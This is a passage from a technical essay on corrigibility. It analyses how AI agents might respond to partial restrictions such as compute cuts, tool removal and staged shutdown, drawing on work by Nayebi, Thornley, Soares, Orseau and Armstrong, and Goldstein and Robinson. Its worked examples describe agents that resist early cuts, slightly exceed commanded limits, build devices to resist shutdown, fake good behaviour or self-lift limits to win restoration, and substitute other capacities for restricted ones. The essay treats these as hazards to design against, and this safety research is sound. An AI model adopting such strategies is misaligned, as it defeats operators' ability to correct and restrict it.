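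The bigger obstacle is that the human in Nayebi's setup can only approve an action or switch the agent off, and the deference score depends only on whether the agent waited for an answer. An agent that waits, receives an order to run at 0.16 and then runs at 0.17 still earns +1. Designers would have to add a score that falls as the overrun grows.

### Errors and long tasks

Real agents would learn these scores imperfectly. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the chance of acting without approval, lying or having avoidable impact is at most

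(shortfall + 4 × scoring error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

The shortfall is how far the agent's policy falls below the best one, and each Δ is the margin by which the weights satisfy one of the three inequalities. Suppose the top weight is 100,000, the smallest margin is 100, and the other margins are much larger. If the agent follows its best policy, the scoring error must be at most 1.25 points, on totals in the hundreds of thousands, to keep the chance of failure below about 5 per cent.

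For longer tasks, every margin must also exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible weighted total, where γ is the weight the agent gives the next step relative to the present one. Nayebi notes that raising α₁ can't achieve this when γ is one half or more, and he suggests capping rewards to limit what later steps can add. But the theorem as stated applies only when γ is below 0.1, because the impact margin is always smaller than α₄ and the largest total is more than 4.5 times α₄. If the smallest impact penalty is 0.01, γ must be below about 0.001. An agent that plans a week's work needs a much larger γ.

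Nayebi also models the gradual erosion of oversight, using a control meter that runs from 0 to 1 and rises with risky actions. His definition of corrigibility forbids any action that raises the expected reading above what it would be if the agent did nothing. This would forbid even slight resistance, as long as the meter registers it. However, his guarantee is weak. If the agent commits none of the failures above, the chance that the meter passes λ within T steps is at most e^(−λ²/2T), where e is the base of natural logarithms. For T = 10 and λ = 0.5, that limit is 98.8 per cent.

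Checking an agent from outside has limits too. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these conditions, though checks over a limited number of steps remain feasible.

### Obedience that no amount of work can outweigh

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue against using finite weights. Their agent receives an instruction to shut down or stay on, and it chooses both whether to comply and how to do its task. They assume that its preferences about the task and about shutdown are independent, which makes its utility a sum of two parts. They prove that the agent will obey both kinds of instruction in every case only if the shutdown part changes with the instruction, so that the agent gets extra utility for obeying.

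That bonus must exceed anything the agent could gain on the task by disobeying. If a task is worth up to 100 points, a bonus of 101 is enough. But an agent that could finish three such tasks by ignoring the order might gain 300, so the bonus has to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work, because infinity plus 80 is no larger than infinity plus 40, so the agent would have no reason to do its task well.

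Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose a lexicographic utility. The agent compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only when they tie, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean, which here means that no amount of task value can equal the value of one act of obedience.

A partial restriction makes the problem of the growing bonus simpler to solve. Since the agent keeps working, designers can give it the bonus for every period in which it stays within the commanded level. A bonus of 101 points per period is then enough however long the work continues, provided designers can measure effective capacity.

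The ranking is hard to learn from examples. If the data include people's preferences but not the instructions they had given, the agent learns to favour shutdown or staying on, depending on which people preferred more often. Benavoli and colleagues think it is more sensible to build in the obedience part and learn only the task part from data. They leave implementing lexicographic utilities to future work.

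### When any risk of an overrun outranks the task

To apply a lexicographic ranking to restriction levels, designers must decide how to score obedience. Suppose the score is 1 if the agent stays within its commanded level and 0 if it doesn't. An agent ordered down to 0.16 may have old processes that take an hour to close, so it can't avoid exceeding that level for a while. Its score is 0 whether it runs at 0.17 or at full capacity, so task performance breaks the tie and the agent runs at full capacity. Marginal deterrence fails here as it did with a flat penalty, except that the penalty is now infinite.

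If the score instead falls with the size of the overrun, the agent keeps overruns small but may stop working. Suppose working at 0.16 carries a one-in-a-million chance of a brief overrun, and standing idle carries none. The agent stands idle and gives up 40 points, so an order for a partial cut has the effect of a shutdown. If designers also counted shortfalls as disobedience, the agent would work, but it would put any effort that could make its compute use more exact ahead of the task.

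Finite weights avoid this problem. If α₁ is 30,100, acting without approval lowers the deference part of the total by 60,200 points, so a one-in-a-million chance of doing so lowers it by only about 0.06.

Benavoli and colleagues raise the same difficulty about a rule against killing. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that gave the rule strict priority might refuse to fetch coffee by car. They reply that shutdown is easier because the instruction is relatively clear and people can model its consequences. The surroundings can also make shutdown safe, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. They consider strict priority much harder for vaguer instructions, but still possible with suitable infrastructure.

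The argument from clarity is weaker for partial restrictions. An order to run at 0.16 doesn't specify whether the limit is an average or a hard cap, or whether it covers the agent's helpers. The argument from infrastructure applies better. If a limiter outside the agent's reach makes overruns impossible, every way of doing the task gets the same obedience score, and the agent can choose among them by value. But if ordinary work could accidentally damage the limiter, even very rarely, the agent again has a reason to do nothing.

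Designers might tell the agent to treat any chance of an overrun below 1 in 1,000 as zero. It could then work normally, but would have no reason to reduce the risk further. If the risk were just under that limit in each of 1,000 separate periods, the chance of at least one overrun would be about 63 per cent.

### Small changes of setting

The stability theorem of Gunter and colleagues covers agents that shut down promptly in one setting, such as testing, and then move to a similar one, such as actual use. But it doesn't exclude small amounts of resistance. They point out that an agent can resist for a while and still shut down. If the limit on the average time to shutdown is ten steps, an agent that resists for eight steps and then shuts down meets it. A designer could even meet a limit of N steps by giving every action a 1-in-N chance of ending the run, though Gunter and colleagues don't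 consider this an adequate solution.

The theorem also requires safe states that the agent can never leave. An agent at 0.16 is not in such a state if operators may later restore its capacity. If the restriction is permanent and inescapable, "running within the commanded level" could count as safe. The theorem would then limit how long the agent takes to comply, but not how far it exceeds the level before complying.

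Slight resistance is also a problem because the theorem assumes that every policy within ε of the best one reaches a safe state. With m = 30 and a cut to 0.64, full compliance is best, but resisting at e = 0.05 is only 0.75 points worse, and at e = 0.01 only 0.11 points worse. For every policy within ε of the best to comply fully, ε would therefore have to be less than 0.11. If the agent can resist by arbitrarily small amounts, no positive ε is small enough. Gunter and colleagues also warn that the changes of setting their theorem permits may be too small to be useful.

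The result for language models limits how fast the probability of eventually shutting down can fall as the setting changes. Suppose there is one safe state, and an agent that hasn't yet shut down carries on for another step with probability 0.9. For small enough changes, the probability of eventual shutdown falls by less than 110 times the size of the change, which combines shifts in the model's inputs and in how the environment responds. If the agent carries on with probability 0.99, the factor is 10,100, so for a change of 0.0001 the limit exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. The guarantee may also be weaker for more capable models, because they can distinguish tests from real use more easily and their internal representations of the two are therefore likely to be further apart.

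In the resistance model, adding a point to L or taking one off m raises resistance by at most 0.005. By contrast, an agent that can only resist completely or not at all may switch from one to the other when its loss changes by a single point. Keeping resistance at exactly zero still requires some slack between L and m. With m = 30, an agent facing a cut to 0.64 has 10 points of slack. If its next job is worth 1.5 times as much, the loss rises to 30 and no slack is left. If the job is worth twice as much, the agent resists at e = 0.05 and recovers 2 of the 40 points it would lose.

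## Series of small restrictions and anticipation

Operators may tighten a restriction in stages instead of all at once. An agent that considers each stage separately may accept all of them, even if it would have resisted the full restriction in one step.

Suppose operators take the agent of the running example from full compute to shutdown in five cuts, lowering c from 1 to 0.64, 0.36, 0.16, 0.04 and 0. Its output falls from 100 to 80, 60, 40, 20 and 0, so each cut lowers output by 20 points. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the operators order all five cuts before the period's work begins.

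In the earlier resistance model, suppressing a cut is uncertain, and e is the chance that the agent's effort stops it. At e = 0.35, an agent whose first unit of resistance uses up value at a rate of 30 points accepts a loss of 20 points but resists shutdown. If it considers only the present order, it therefore accepts all five 20-point cuts and ends up switched off.

### Looking further ahead

Now suppose that each completed cut leads to the next with a probability of 50 per cent, and that stopping one cut ends the series. At the first cut, the agent's expected loss is

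20 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625) = 38.75

This is more than 30, so the agent resists.

| Cut | Loss from this cut alone | Expected loss including later cuts | Best e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.64 | 20 | 38.75 | 0.044 |
| 0.64 to 0.36 | 20 | 37.5 | 0.038 |
| 0.36 to 0.16 | 20 | 35 | 0.025 |
| 0.16 to 0.04 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.04 to 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The table ignores the agent's option of resisting later cuts as well, but including it lowers the first expected loss only to 38.66.

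The agent therefore resists most at the first and mildest step, because it foresees the later ones. It resists there even though it would keep four-fifths of its output, yet does not resist at all when the order switches it off. An operator who tries a mild cut first to find out how the agent would respond to a severe one could draw the wrong conclusion.

Whether the agent resists the first cut depends on how likely the later cuts are and on whether stopping the first would prevent them. With these figures, it resists the first cut only if each cut leads to the next with a probability above about 34 per cent. If operators order each cut for a separate reason, such as a new job that needs processors, stopping the first leaves the rest just as likely, so the agent can gain only 20 points by resisting. In the 50 per cent case, it resists the first cut only if stopping it would prevent more than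 about 53 per cent of the expected later losses.

The agent must also predict its own later choices and reason back from them, as Thornley's condition of Backward Induction requires. Thorstad notes that some authors reject this as a principle for choosing over time.

If every cut is certain to lead to the next, dividing a shutdown into stages gives the agent more chances to stop it. The agent's best resistance is about 0.31 at the first cut, 0.24 at the second, 0.15 at the third, 0.05 at the fourth and zero at the last. It has about a 57 per cent chance of stopping the series at some point, compared with 35 per cent for a single shutdown order.

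A cut may also weaken the agent's ability to resist the next one, for example by removing its network access. If the first cut makes all later resistance impossible, the agent resists that cut at 0.35 instead of 0.31. When each cut leads to the next only half the time, the difference is negligible.

### Shifting power between states

Political scientists have studied a similar problem between states. James Fearon argued in 1995 that a declining state may attack a rising rival, even though a peaceful deal would leave both better off, because the rival can't commit to honouring the deal once it is stronger. Robert Powell later argued that this commitment problem underlies several explanations of war, and that it arises when power shifts quickly and the shift is large compared with what fighting destroys.

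Suppose two states divide a territory that yields 100 a year for two years. A war uses up 10 for each side and gives the winner everything from then on. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only a 30 per cent chance next year. If it attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year and 20 next year, because its rival need offer only what the declining state could expect from fighting then. That total of 120 is less than 130, so it attacks. If its chance of winning next year were 60 per cent, it could get up to 150 by waiting, and a peaceful deal would be possible.

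Fearon also considered concessions that change the balance of power, such as ceding strategic territory. He found that a state may rationally keep conceding if each concession weakens it only slightly, and that war becomes a danger when a single concession changes the balance abruptly. The corresponding danger with an agent would arise if it learned beforehand that a single cut would remove much of its ability to resist.

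In his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling described how small steps can defeat a commitment. A child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank and puts his feet in. Then he stands up and wades a little, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. No single step seems serious enough to punish. Schelling called this salami tactics, because someone takes the whole sausage in thin slices. An operator could use these tactics against an agent that considers each cut alone, but an agent could also use them against the operator by running at 0.17 instead of 0.16, then at 0.18, and so on.

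These results are about states, which can fight and have no authority above them. An operator who controls an AI agent's hardware can usually impose a restriction whatever the agent does, and the agent may have no preference between restriction levels. The comparison supports the reasoning about early resistance, but it is not evidence that agents will resist.

### Safe interruptibility

An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without planning ahead, because being interrupted lowers the rewards that follow some of its actions. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, people switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns 0.5 on average,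 so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out.

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. During an interruption the agent follows a policy that the operators have chosen, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. If π is the agent's usual policy and π_INT is the operators' policy, the agent actually follows the mixture

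θI × π_INT + (1 − θI) × π

I is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the current situation calls for an interruption, and θ caps the probability that the agent is then interrupted. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, whatever the operators' policy and whenever they apply it, θ can be raised towards 1 through some sequence of values that lets the agent learn to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

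An agent that plans optimally for its interruptions fails this test. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, one route is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 if interruptions take effect more than half the time. Another route is worth 1.8, and operators never interrupt it. The agent takes the second route, so it is never interrupted and never returns to the better route.

Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, passes the test. It keeps an estimate, called Q, of the total reward that follows from each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards

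reward + γ × (highest Q in the next state)

Q-learning uses the value of the best next action even if an interruption forces the agent to take a different one. Suppose that in the next state carrying on is worth 10, stopping is worth 0, and the agent is forced to stop half the time. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, Q-learning passes back a value of 10.

A closely related method, Sarsa, uses the Q of the action the agent actually takes next. In the same example, Sarsa passes back 5 on average, so the interruptions make the earlier action look worse and the agent learns to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by using an action drawn from the agent's own policy in the calculation, instead of the action the interruption forced.

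The proofs assume that the agent can reach every state from every other and tries every action in every state infinitely often. Constant interruptions would prevent this, so θ has to start below 1. One of the paper's formulas allows θ = 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a state, so the agent would still ignore one order in ten in a state it had visited 100 times. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an ideal agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. With θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), that agent would still ignore about 7 per cent of orders after a million steps. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, can easily be made safe in this sense. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models with rewards.

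### When the agent keeps some of its choices

Some partial restrictions fit the definition. For example, a compute limit of 0.64 could force the agent to wait on 36 of every 100 steps, with waiting as the operators' policy. Gunter and colleagues also describe Orseau and Armstrong's work broadly, as a way to make agents that don't resist changes to their actions, including shutdown.

Removing a tool fits the definition of interruption less well. An interruption replaces the agent's policy with one that the operators have fixed, but an agent without its browser still chooses among its remaining tools. The Q-learning proof can be extended to this case if the agent can occasionally use the browser, because Q-learning learns correct values from any behaviour that tries every action often enough. However, it learns the values for an agent with no restriction.

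Suppose an agent without a browser can either compile a list of web pages to read next, which is worth 10 if it can open them, or summarise files it already has, which is worth 6. Q-learning values the list at 10 because its calculation still includes the browser, so the agent compiles a list that it can't use. Designers could limit the calculation to permitted actions. The agent would then summarise the files, but it would also learn that situations with a restriction are worth 6 instead of 10, which gives it a reason to avoid them. So including unavailable actions in the calculation makes Q-learning ignore interruptions, but it also makes Q-learning a poor way to learn to work under a lasting restriction.

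A Q-learning agent of this kind would also learn nothing from the fact that one restriction tends to lead to another, so it would have no reason to resist the first in order to prevent the rest. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that learns of a coming restriction in some other way, such as by reading its operator's plans.

### Managing the news

An agent can also gain by arranging in advance which events will lead to a restriction. Soares and colleagues found this flaw in their own version of utility indifference. After a button press, their version gives the agent the utility it would expect *given* that nobody presses the button.

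In their example, the agent will watch a coin toss that is worth 10 to it if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could first build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then imply heads, so the agent would expect 10 if the button is not pressed, and the compensating term would also give it 10 if the button is pressed. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though doing so does not make heads more likely.

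The same agent would dismantle a device that would press the button if a coin landed heads. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage after every disappointment so that its programmers would press the button. Soares and colleagues compare this with evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates about the world. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that the problem might be solved if the agent reasoned about what would happen if the button were not pressed, instead of treating the fact that it was not pressed as evidence.

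*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reproduces material from MIRI, points out that if the compensation is fixed, each setback gives the agent a new reason to press the button. In the running example, the bonuses are 0, 20, 60 and 100. A setback that halves output leaves totals of 50 at full capacity, 60 at 0.64, 80 at 0.16 and 100 at shutdown, so the agent would welcome every further cut.

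A series of restrictions gives an agent more opportunities to manage the news. Suppose each of four periods is equally likely to bring good work, worth 100 at full capacity, or poor work, worth 60. Without cuts, the agent expects to produce 320 in total. If compensation has the flaw that Soares and colleagues describe, the agent can raise its expected score to 400 by arranging a cut to 0.64 of capacity whenever the work is poor. Its expected real output falls to 296, because poor periods now produce 48 instead of 60. A routine cut is also likely to be easier to cause than a shutdown, since a slow test run or a false alarm might be enough.

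### Thornley's coin and robot

Thornley acknowledges that agents satisfying Neutrality+ manage the news too. In his example, an agent earns $2 in its first two steps, and a coin toss determines how much it can earn in a third. After bad news, the agent works for the third step but earns nothing more. After good news, it would earn another $3, but there is an 80 per cent chance that people shut it down first. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown after good news, reducing the chance of shutdown to 20 per cent.

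| What the agent does | Average total in a short run | Average total in a long run |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't build the robot | $2 | $2.50 |
| Builds the robot | $2 | $3.33 |

Without the robot, a long run usually means the news was bad. Building it makes more long runs follow good news, which raises the average total for long runs. The agent ignores how likely each length is but considers what each length implies about the coin, so it builds the robot.

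Thornley expects this to cause little trouble in practice. The agent has to commit itself before the news arrives. If it waits until after good news, it allows shutdown, because that gives it $1 more than resisting at either length. Building the robot will also use up resources. The agent with equal scales would pay at most about 42 cents for the robot, so it doesn't build one that costs $1.

The agent also will not give anything up to hide the robot. In another version of the example, building the robot openly saves 50 cents but raises the chance of immediate shutdown from 1 to 99 per cent, and the agent builds it openly.

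When committing takes little effort and is hard to notice, Thornley expects agents mostly to arrange their own immediate shutdown unless they get the very best news. He considers that fairly benign. An agent that arranged its own cuts in the same way would be safe to restrict, but it would spend most of its time at low capacity.

A series of restrictions weakens the argument from cost, because the agent may be able to reuse the same device. Suppose Thornley's figures describe one round of work, with a cut in place of shutdown, and the agent is neutral between restriction schedules with equal scales. A $1 device isn't worth building for one or two rounds, but over three independent rounds it is worth up to $1.25 to the agent, so the agent builds it.

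The need to commit in advance may also be a weaker safeguard than it seems. Agents with incomplete preferences can be vulnerable to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave them paying for something they could have had for free. Thornley replies that such agents can protect themselves by making a plan and sticking to it. But an agent that can do this might also be able to plan to resist after good news and then do so, without building anything.

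He could answer that avoiding a money pump requires less commitment than resisting after good news. To avoid the pump, the agent only has to follow its plan when choosing between options it doesn't rank, whereas resisting after good news means choosing an option it likes less. Whether training could produce only the weaker commitment is an open question.

### Credible limits on further cuts

An agent that resists the first cut because of what may follow has less reason to resist if operators can credibly limit later cuts. Suppose the agent in the five-cut example is sure that operators will never go below 0.36. Its expected loss at the first cut falls from 38.75 to 20 + 10 = 30, and it no longer resists. If operators promise not to go below 0.64, the agent accepts the first cut even if it thinks there is only a 47 per cent chance that they will keep the promise.

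A record of restraint can have the same effect. If only one cut in five has led to another and the agent expects this to continue, its expected loss at the first cut is about 25.

But a promise never to go below 0.64 would rule out shutdown, which operators need to keep available. They could instead limit routine cuts and decide on emergency shutdowns separately. If the chance of an emergency shutdown is 2 per cent whether or not the agent accepts the first cut, that chance gives the agent no extra reason to resist the cut.

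The agent also has to believe that the limit will hold. In Fearon's account, nobody can make the stronger state keep its promises. Operators might make their limit more credible by requiring a second person to approve any further routine cut, or by having the software that enforces such cuts block any that go below a set minimum. A promise in the agent's instructions would be less convincing if the agent couldn't check it, or if operators had broken an earlier one.

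Such limits don't stop an agent from managing the news, because it can still arrange for permitted cuts to follow bad news. Operators could prevent this by scheduling cuts for fixed dates, whatever the agent does or learns. Stopping one cut would then not prevent the next, so the agent would also lose its extra reason to resist the first.

A fixed timetable creates a different problem, which Orseau and Armstrong leave for future work. If operators interrupt an agent for an hour every night at 2:00, they want it to prepare by putting its current tasks in order. An agent that has learned to act as if no interruption will come might, at 1:30, start an hour-long job that can't be paused.

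## What a restricted agent gains from having limits lifted

An agent that operators have switched off makes no more choices, so it can affect their decisions only through what it left behind. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) imagines people who seal an AI in a closed environment, shut it down, and only then read its answers to their scientific questions. The AI might have designed those answers to trick them into reactivating it.

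An agent under a partial restriction can work towards restoration for as long as the restriction lasts. At c = 0.16 it produces 40 points a period instead of 100, so restoration is worth 60 points a period. If the agent expects ten more periods of work, restoration is worth 600 points. An action that makes restoration 5 percentage points more likely is then worth 30 points, or three-quarters of what the agent now produces in a period. If operators already plan to lift the restriction after one period, the agent can gain at most 60 points by hurrying them.

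### Ways to seek restoration

The agent can ask for the limit to be lifted and give reasons. It can do good work within the limit and hope that operators will trust it with more. It can make itself look safer than it is, for example by leaving failures out of its reports. Or it can act without authority, for example by raising its own limit.

Besides their five desiderata for the button, Soares and colleagues gave four requirements for a corrigible system in general. It should tolerate or help with correction, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it. The second requirement forbids an agent from trying to appear safer than it is. An agent that openly raises its own limit deceives nobody, but it violates the first and fourth requirements. Asking honestly for a higher limit, or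 earning one through good work, is compatible with all four. Thornley makes a similar distinction about shutdown, where an agent resists if it avoids shutdown by manipulating the user but not if it does so by satisfying the user.

It is hard to distinguish manipulation from honest behavior in a formal model. In the 2015 theorems, a manipulative agent gives up some task value to make a button press less likely. Soares and colleagues point out that an honest agent can do the same. For example, it might take extra trouble to ensure that a new helper program is corrigible, which might help convince the programmers that the agent is corrigible too. Thornley says that what counts as resistance depends partly on what people want, which is one reason he expects it to be hard to train agents to be averse to resisting. An agent that asks for more compute every hour, or sends a true but one-sided report,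 is harder to classify than one that lies.

Soares and colleagues also warn against relying on penalties for deception. An agent that still gains by changing its programmers' beliefs has a reason to search for unusual methods that the penalty doesn't cover. They consider it a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if its makers expect the search to fail. A restricted agent can keep searching while the restriction lasts, and each report it writes gives it another chance to influence its programmers' beliefs.

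### After the restriction takes effect

With utility indifference, compensating the agent only once leaves it with as much to gain from restoration as before, so designers have to recalculate the compensation whenever the level changes. Recalculating it removes the agent's incentive to seek restoration by any method, including harmless ones. Suppose the agent could help operators decide whether to trust it by documenting its work, which would take 1 point of effort. Its total is 100 at every level, so documenting the work would reduce the total to 99 whatever the operators decided. Operators who want the documentation have to make it part of the task.

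Neutrality between levels has the same effect. Suppose taking extra care uses up 1 point of output and raises the chance of restoration from 10 to 90 per cent. Expected output would rise from 46 to 93. The neutral agent still doesn't take the extra care, because it would produce 1 point less at either level. Promising restoration therefore influences the agent no more than threatening further cuts does.

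Thorstad points out that the output lost through neutrality about run length has no upper limit, because it grows with whatever the agent could have achieved in a longer run. Neutrality about restoration also has no upper limit on lost output if operators wait for the agent to earn restoration. Operators can avoid much of this loss by lifting the restriction as soon as they judge it safe. An agent that satisfies only the original form of POST will try to earn or take restoration, because it treats the cut as an injury it can recover from.

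An agent that is unsure what people want may not value restoration at all. In the earlier example where work slows other systems, the agent learns from an order to run at 0.16 that the harm h is 125. Returning to full capacity would raise output by 60 but turn a net gain of 20 into a net loss of 25.

Suppose the agent suspects that its operators reacted to a false alarm and that h is still 50. If the order was a mistake, lifting the limit itself would raise the net value from 32 to 50, a gain of 18 points. If the order was justified, the agent would lose 45 points, so lifting the limit is worthwhile only if it thinks a mistake is more than 71 per cent likely. Asking the operators to check is better if they always reach the right answer, since the agent then risks nothing. But if they uphold every justified order and reverse only half of the mistaken ones, an agent more than 83 per cent sure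 of a mistake does better by lifting the limit itself. The agent could also gain by misleading the operators into lifting the limit. An agent that is uncertain about what people want therefore has reason to prefer honest requests only while it trusts its operators' judgement enough.

### Earning restoration through good behaviour

Operators might promise to restore capacity after n periods without misconduct. The following example is a short derivation, not a published result.

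Suppose half of all agents are safe and never misbehave. The other half can gain 10 points in any period by misbehaving, for example by reading customer files without permission. Operators detect each act of misbehavior with probability d. An agent they catch stays at 0.16 permanently and gets no further chance to misbehave.

Without a promise of restoration, unsafe agents misbehave in every period. If d is 0.5, only one in eight of them gets through three periods uncaught. After three periods with a clean record, the probability that an agent is safe therefore rises from 50 to 89 per cent.

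Now suppose operators promise that three clean periods will earn ten periods at full capacity, worth 600 points. By misbehaving, an unsafe agent would gain 10 points but lose an expected 300 points of that reward, so it behaves. Every agent then has a clean record, so the probability that any one of them is safe remains 50 per cent.

The table shows the probability that an agent is safe after three clean periods.

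| Chance of detection | No promise | Prize of 60 | Prize of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 58% | 58% | 50% |
| 1% | 51% | 51% | 51% |

Unsafe agents behave when the chance of detection, d, times the prize is more than 10. Good monitoring therefore makes a clean record informative only if the prize is too small to change the agent's behaviour. With a prize of 600, three clean periods can't raise the probability that the agent is safe above about 51 per cent, however good the monitoring is, because any chance of detection low enough for unsafe agents to misbehave is also too low to catch many of them. With a prize of 60, the maximum is about 63 per cent.

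Promising to lift an agent's limits improves its behaviour while the promise lasts, which may be what the operators mainly want. But good behaviour during that time is weak evidence of what the agent will do once the limits are lifted. Unsafe agents may even have the most to gain from full capacity, because they could use it for further misconduct.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson 2024) describes how a dangerous AI that recognises a test may imitate a safe one so that people release it. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that pursues its programmers' intended goal only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. A promise to lift restrictions makes such imitation easier, because the agent knows what it will gain and how long it must behave.

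A longer trial can help if the job has a fixed length. Suppose the job lasts 13 periods and d is 0.1. A 12-period trial leaves only one period at full capacity, so the prize falls to 60 and unsafe agents misbehave. About 28 per cent of them escape detection, and a clean record raises an agent's probability of being safe to 78 per cent. But a safe agent then spends nine more periods at 0.16 than it would with a three-period trial, and its output falls by 540 points.

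Operators could also keep monitoring after restoration and cut capacity again if they find misconduct. If d is 0.5 and at least one more period remains, the agent's expected loss from misconduct is at least 30 points, enough to deter misconduct worth 25 points. This threat doesn't deter misconduct in the last period, because the agent has no later capacity to lose.

If the unsafe agents are neutral between levels, they misbehave as they would have without the promise, so with d at 0.5 a clean record again raises the probability of safety to 89 per cent. Neutrality makes agents reckless, but it also makes their records more informative. Operators could rely on this only if they knew in advance that an agent was neutral.

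### Agents with the goal of being shut down

Goldstein and Robinson propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Developers would put obstacles between the AI and shutdown, and remove them in exchange for useful work. In one example, the shutdown button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock. If the AI learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down instead of using its new skill against people. Conitzer suggests making shutdown the primary goal and a useful task the secondary one, or promising shutdown in return for good work. In an earlier model by Martin and colleagues (2016), the agent gets zero reward in shutdown and negative rewards everywhere else. It therefore seeks shutdown at once, and Gunter and colleagues consider such an agent fairly safe but not very useful.

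Whether such an agent would welcome a cut in capacity depends on how shutdown is defined and on whether the cut brings shutdown closer.

Goldstein and Robinson suggest defining shutdown as compute use below some threshold. If the threshold is 0.05, a cut to 0.04 fulfils a shutdown-seeking agent's goal, although in the running example the agent would still produce 20 points a period. The agent would welcome the cut and oppose restoration. Goldstein and Robinson argue that a shutdown-seeking AI can't keep taking precautions after it succeeds, because it has stopped running. But an agent at 0.04 is still running and could take steps to keep its compute low.

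An agent can also welcome a cut that stays above the threshold if it makes shutdown more likely. In the earlier series of five cuts, each cut leads to the next half the time, so the first gives about a 6 per cent chance of reaching shutdown. An agent that ranks shutdown above its task would give up 20 points for that chance.

But if the agent has to earn its shutdown, it may oppose a cut in its capacity. Suppose developers promise to shut it down once it has produced 200 points, which takes two periods at full capacity and five at a capacity of 0.16. An agent that wants to shut down soon then has a reason to resist the cut and to seek restoration, much as an ordinary agent would. Conitzer warns that a shutdown-seeking agent may gather power while it can't yet shut itself down, possibly in order to do so.

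Removing a tool can give an agent a reason to get round the restriction. In one of Conitzer's designs, visiting a particular website gives the agent access to its off-switch, so an agent that gains unrestricted web access can shut itself down immediately. Blocking that website would remove this safeguard and give the agent a reason to get round the block.

Goldstein and Robinson use this dislike of delay to discourage misbehaviour. An agent that wants to be shut down might misbehave so that people shut it down. They propose a "slow shutdown", in which operators cut the agent's compute so far that it can't manipulate anyone or speed up its shutdown, but don't quite switch it off. Suppose immediate shutdown is worth 100 points to the agent and each period of delay reduces that value by 10 per cent. If misbehaving brings shutdown after one period, it is worth 90, while finishing the task in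 five periods is worth 59. A slow shutdown lasting ten periods reduces the value of misbehaving to 35, so the agent does the task. An agent that cares only whether shutdown eventually happens would ignore the delay, as well as any partial restriction that didn't change the chance of shutdown.

Training might give an agent a slightly different goal from the one developers intended. Goldstein and Robinson mention an agent that tries to maximise the number of times it shuts down. Such an agent would want to be restored after each shutdown so that it could shut down again. They also expect that a shutdown-seeking agent may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal. If operators cut its capacity in order to retrain it, the agent could therefore resist the retraining even if it had welcomed the cut.

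Restoration also creates a problem for Conitzer's informal proof that developers who use his design will never create a dangerously capable AI. The proof assumes that developers first test a less capable AI that can already reach the off-switch, that this AI shuts itself down at once, and that the developers then stop building stronger ones. If more compute makes an agent more capable, restoring it from 0.16 to full capacity in one step could skip the levels at which it would have shut itself down and so revealed a dangerous ability. Operators could instead restore it in stages, for example to 0.36 and then 0.64, and test it at each stage, but they would have to stop if it shut itself down. Conitzer worries that people might make the off-switch harder to reach and carry on.

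## Replacing a restricted capacity with another

An agent that can't get its compute back may be able to compensate with something else it is allowed to use. Suppose it has two capacities, compute c and tool access t, such as the number of searches it may run in a period. Both start at 1, and at those levels each of the four tasks below is worth 100 points. Operators then cut c to 0.25. The figures come from short derivations, not published results.

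| Task | Value | Value after the cut | Tool access that restores 100 | Worth of more tools before the cut | Worth after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 100√(ct) | 50 | 4 | 50 | 25 |
| Sum | 50(c + t) | 62.5 | 1.75 | 50 | 50 |
| Bottleneck | 100 × the smaller of c and t | 25 | No amount | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled | 100√((c + t)/2) | 79.1 | 1.75 | 25 | 31.6 |

The last two columns give the shadow price of tool access, in points per unit of t, for a small increase from t = 1.

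In the product task, an agent left with a quarter of its compute needs four times the tool access to make up for the loss. The bottleneck task needs both capacities in fixed proportion, as when an agent must read every page that a search returns. Finding more pages doesn't help if the agent lacks the compute to read them. The sum and pooled tasks both need 0.75 of extra tool access, because only the total of c and t matters. But cutting compute makes additional tool access more useful only in the pooled task, where returns to that total diminish.

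### When a cut makes another capacity worth more

The worth of a little more tool access is the derivative ∂V/∂t. A cut in compute from c₀ to c₁ changes it by

−∫ (∂²V/∂c∂t) dc, taken from c₁ to c₀

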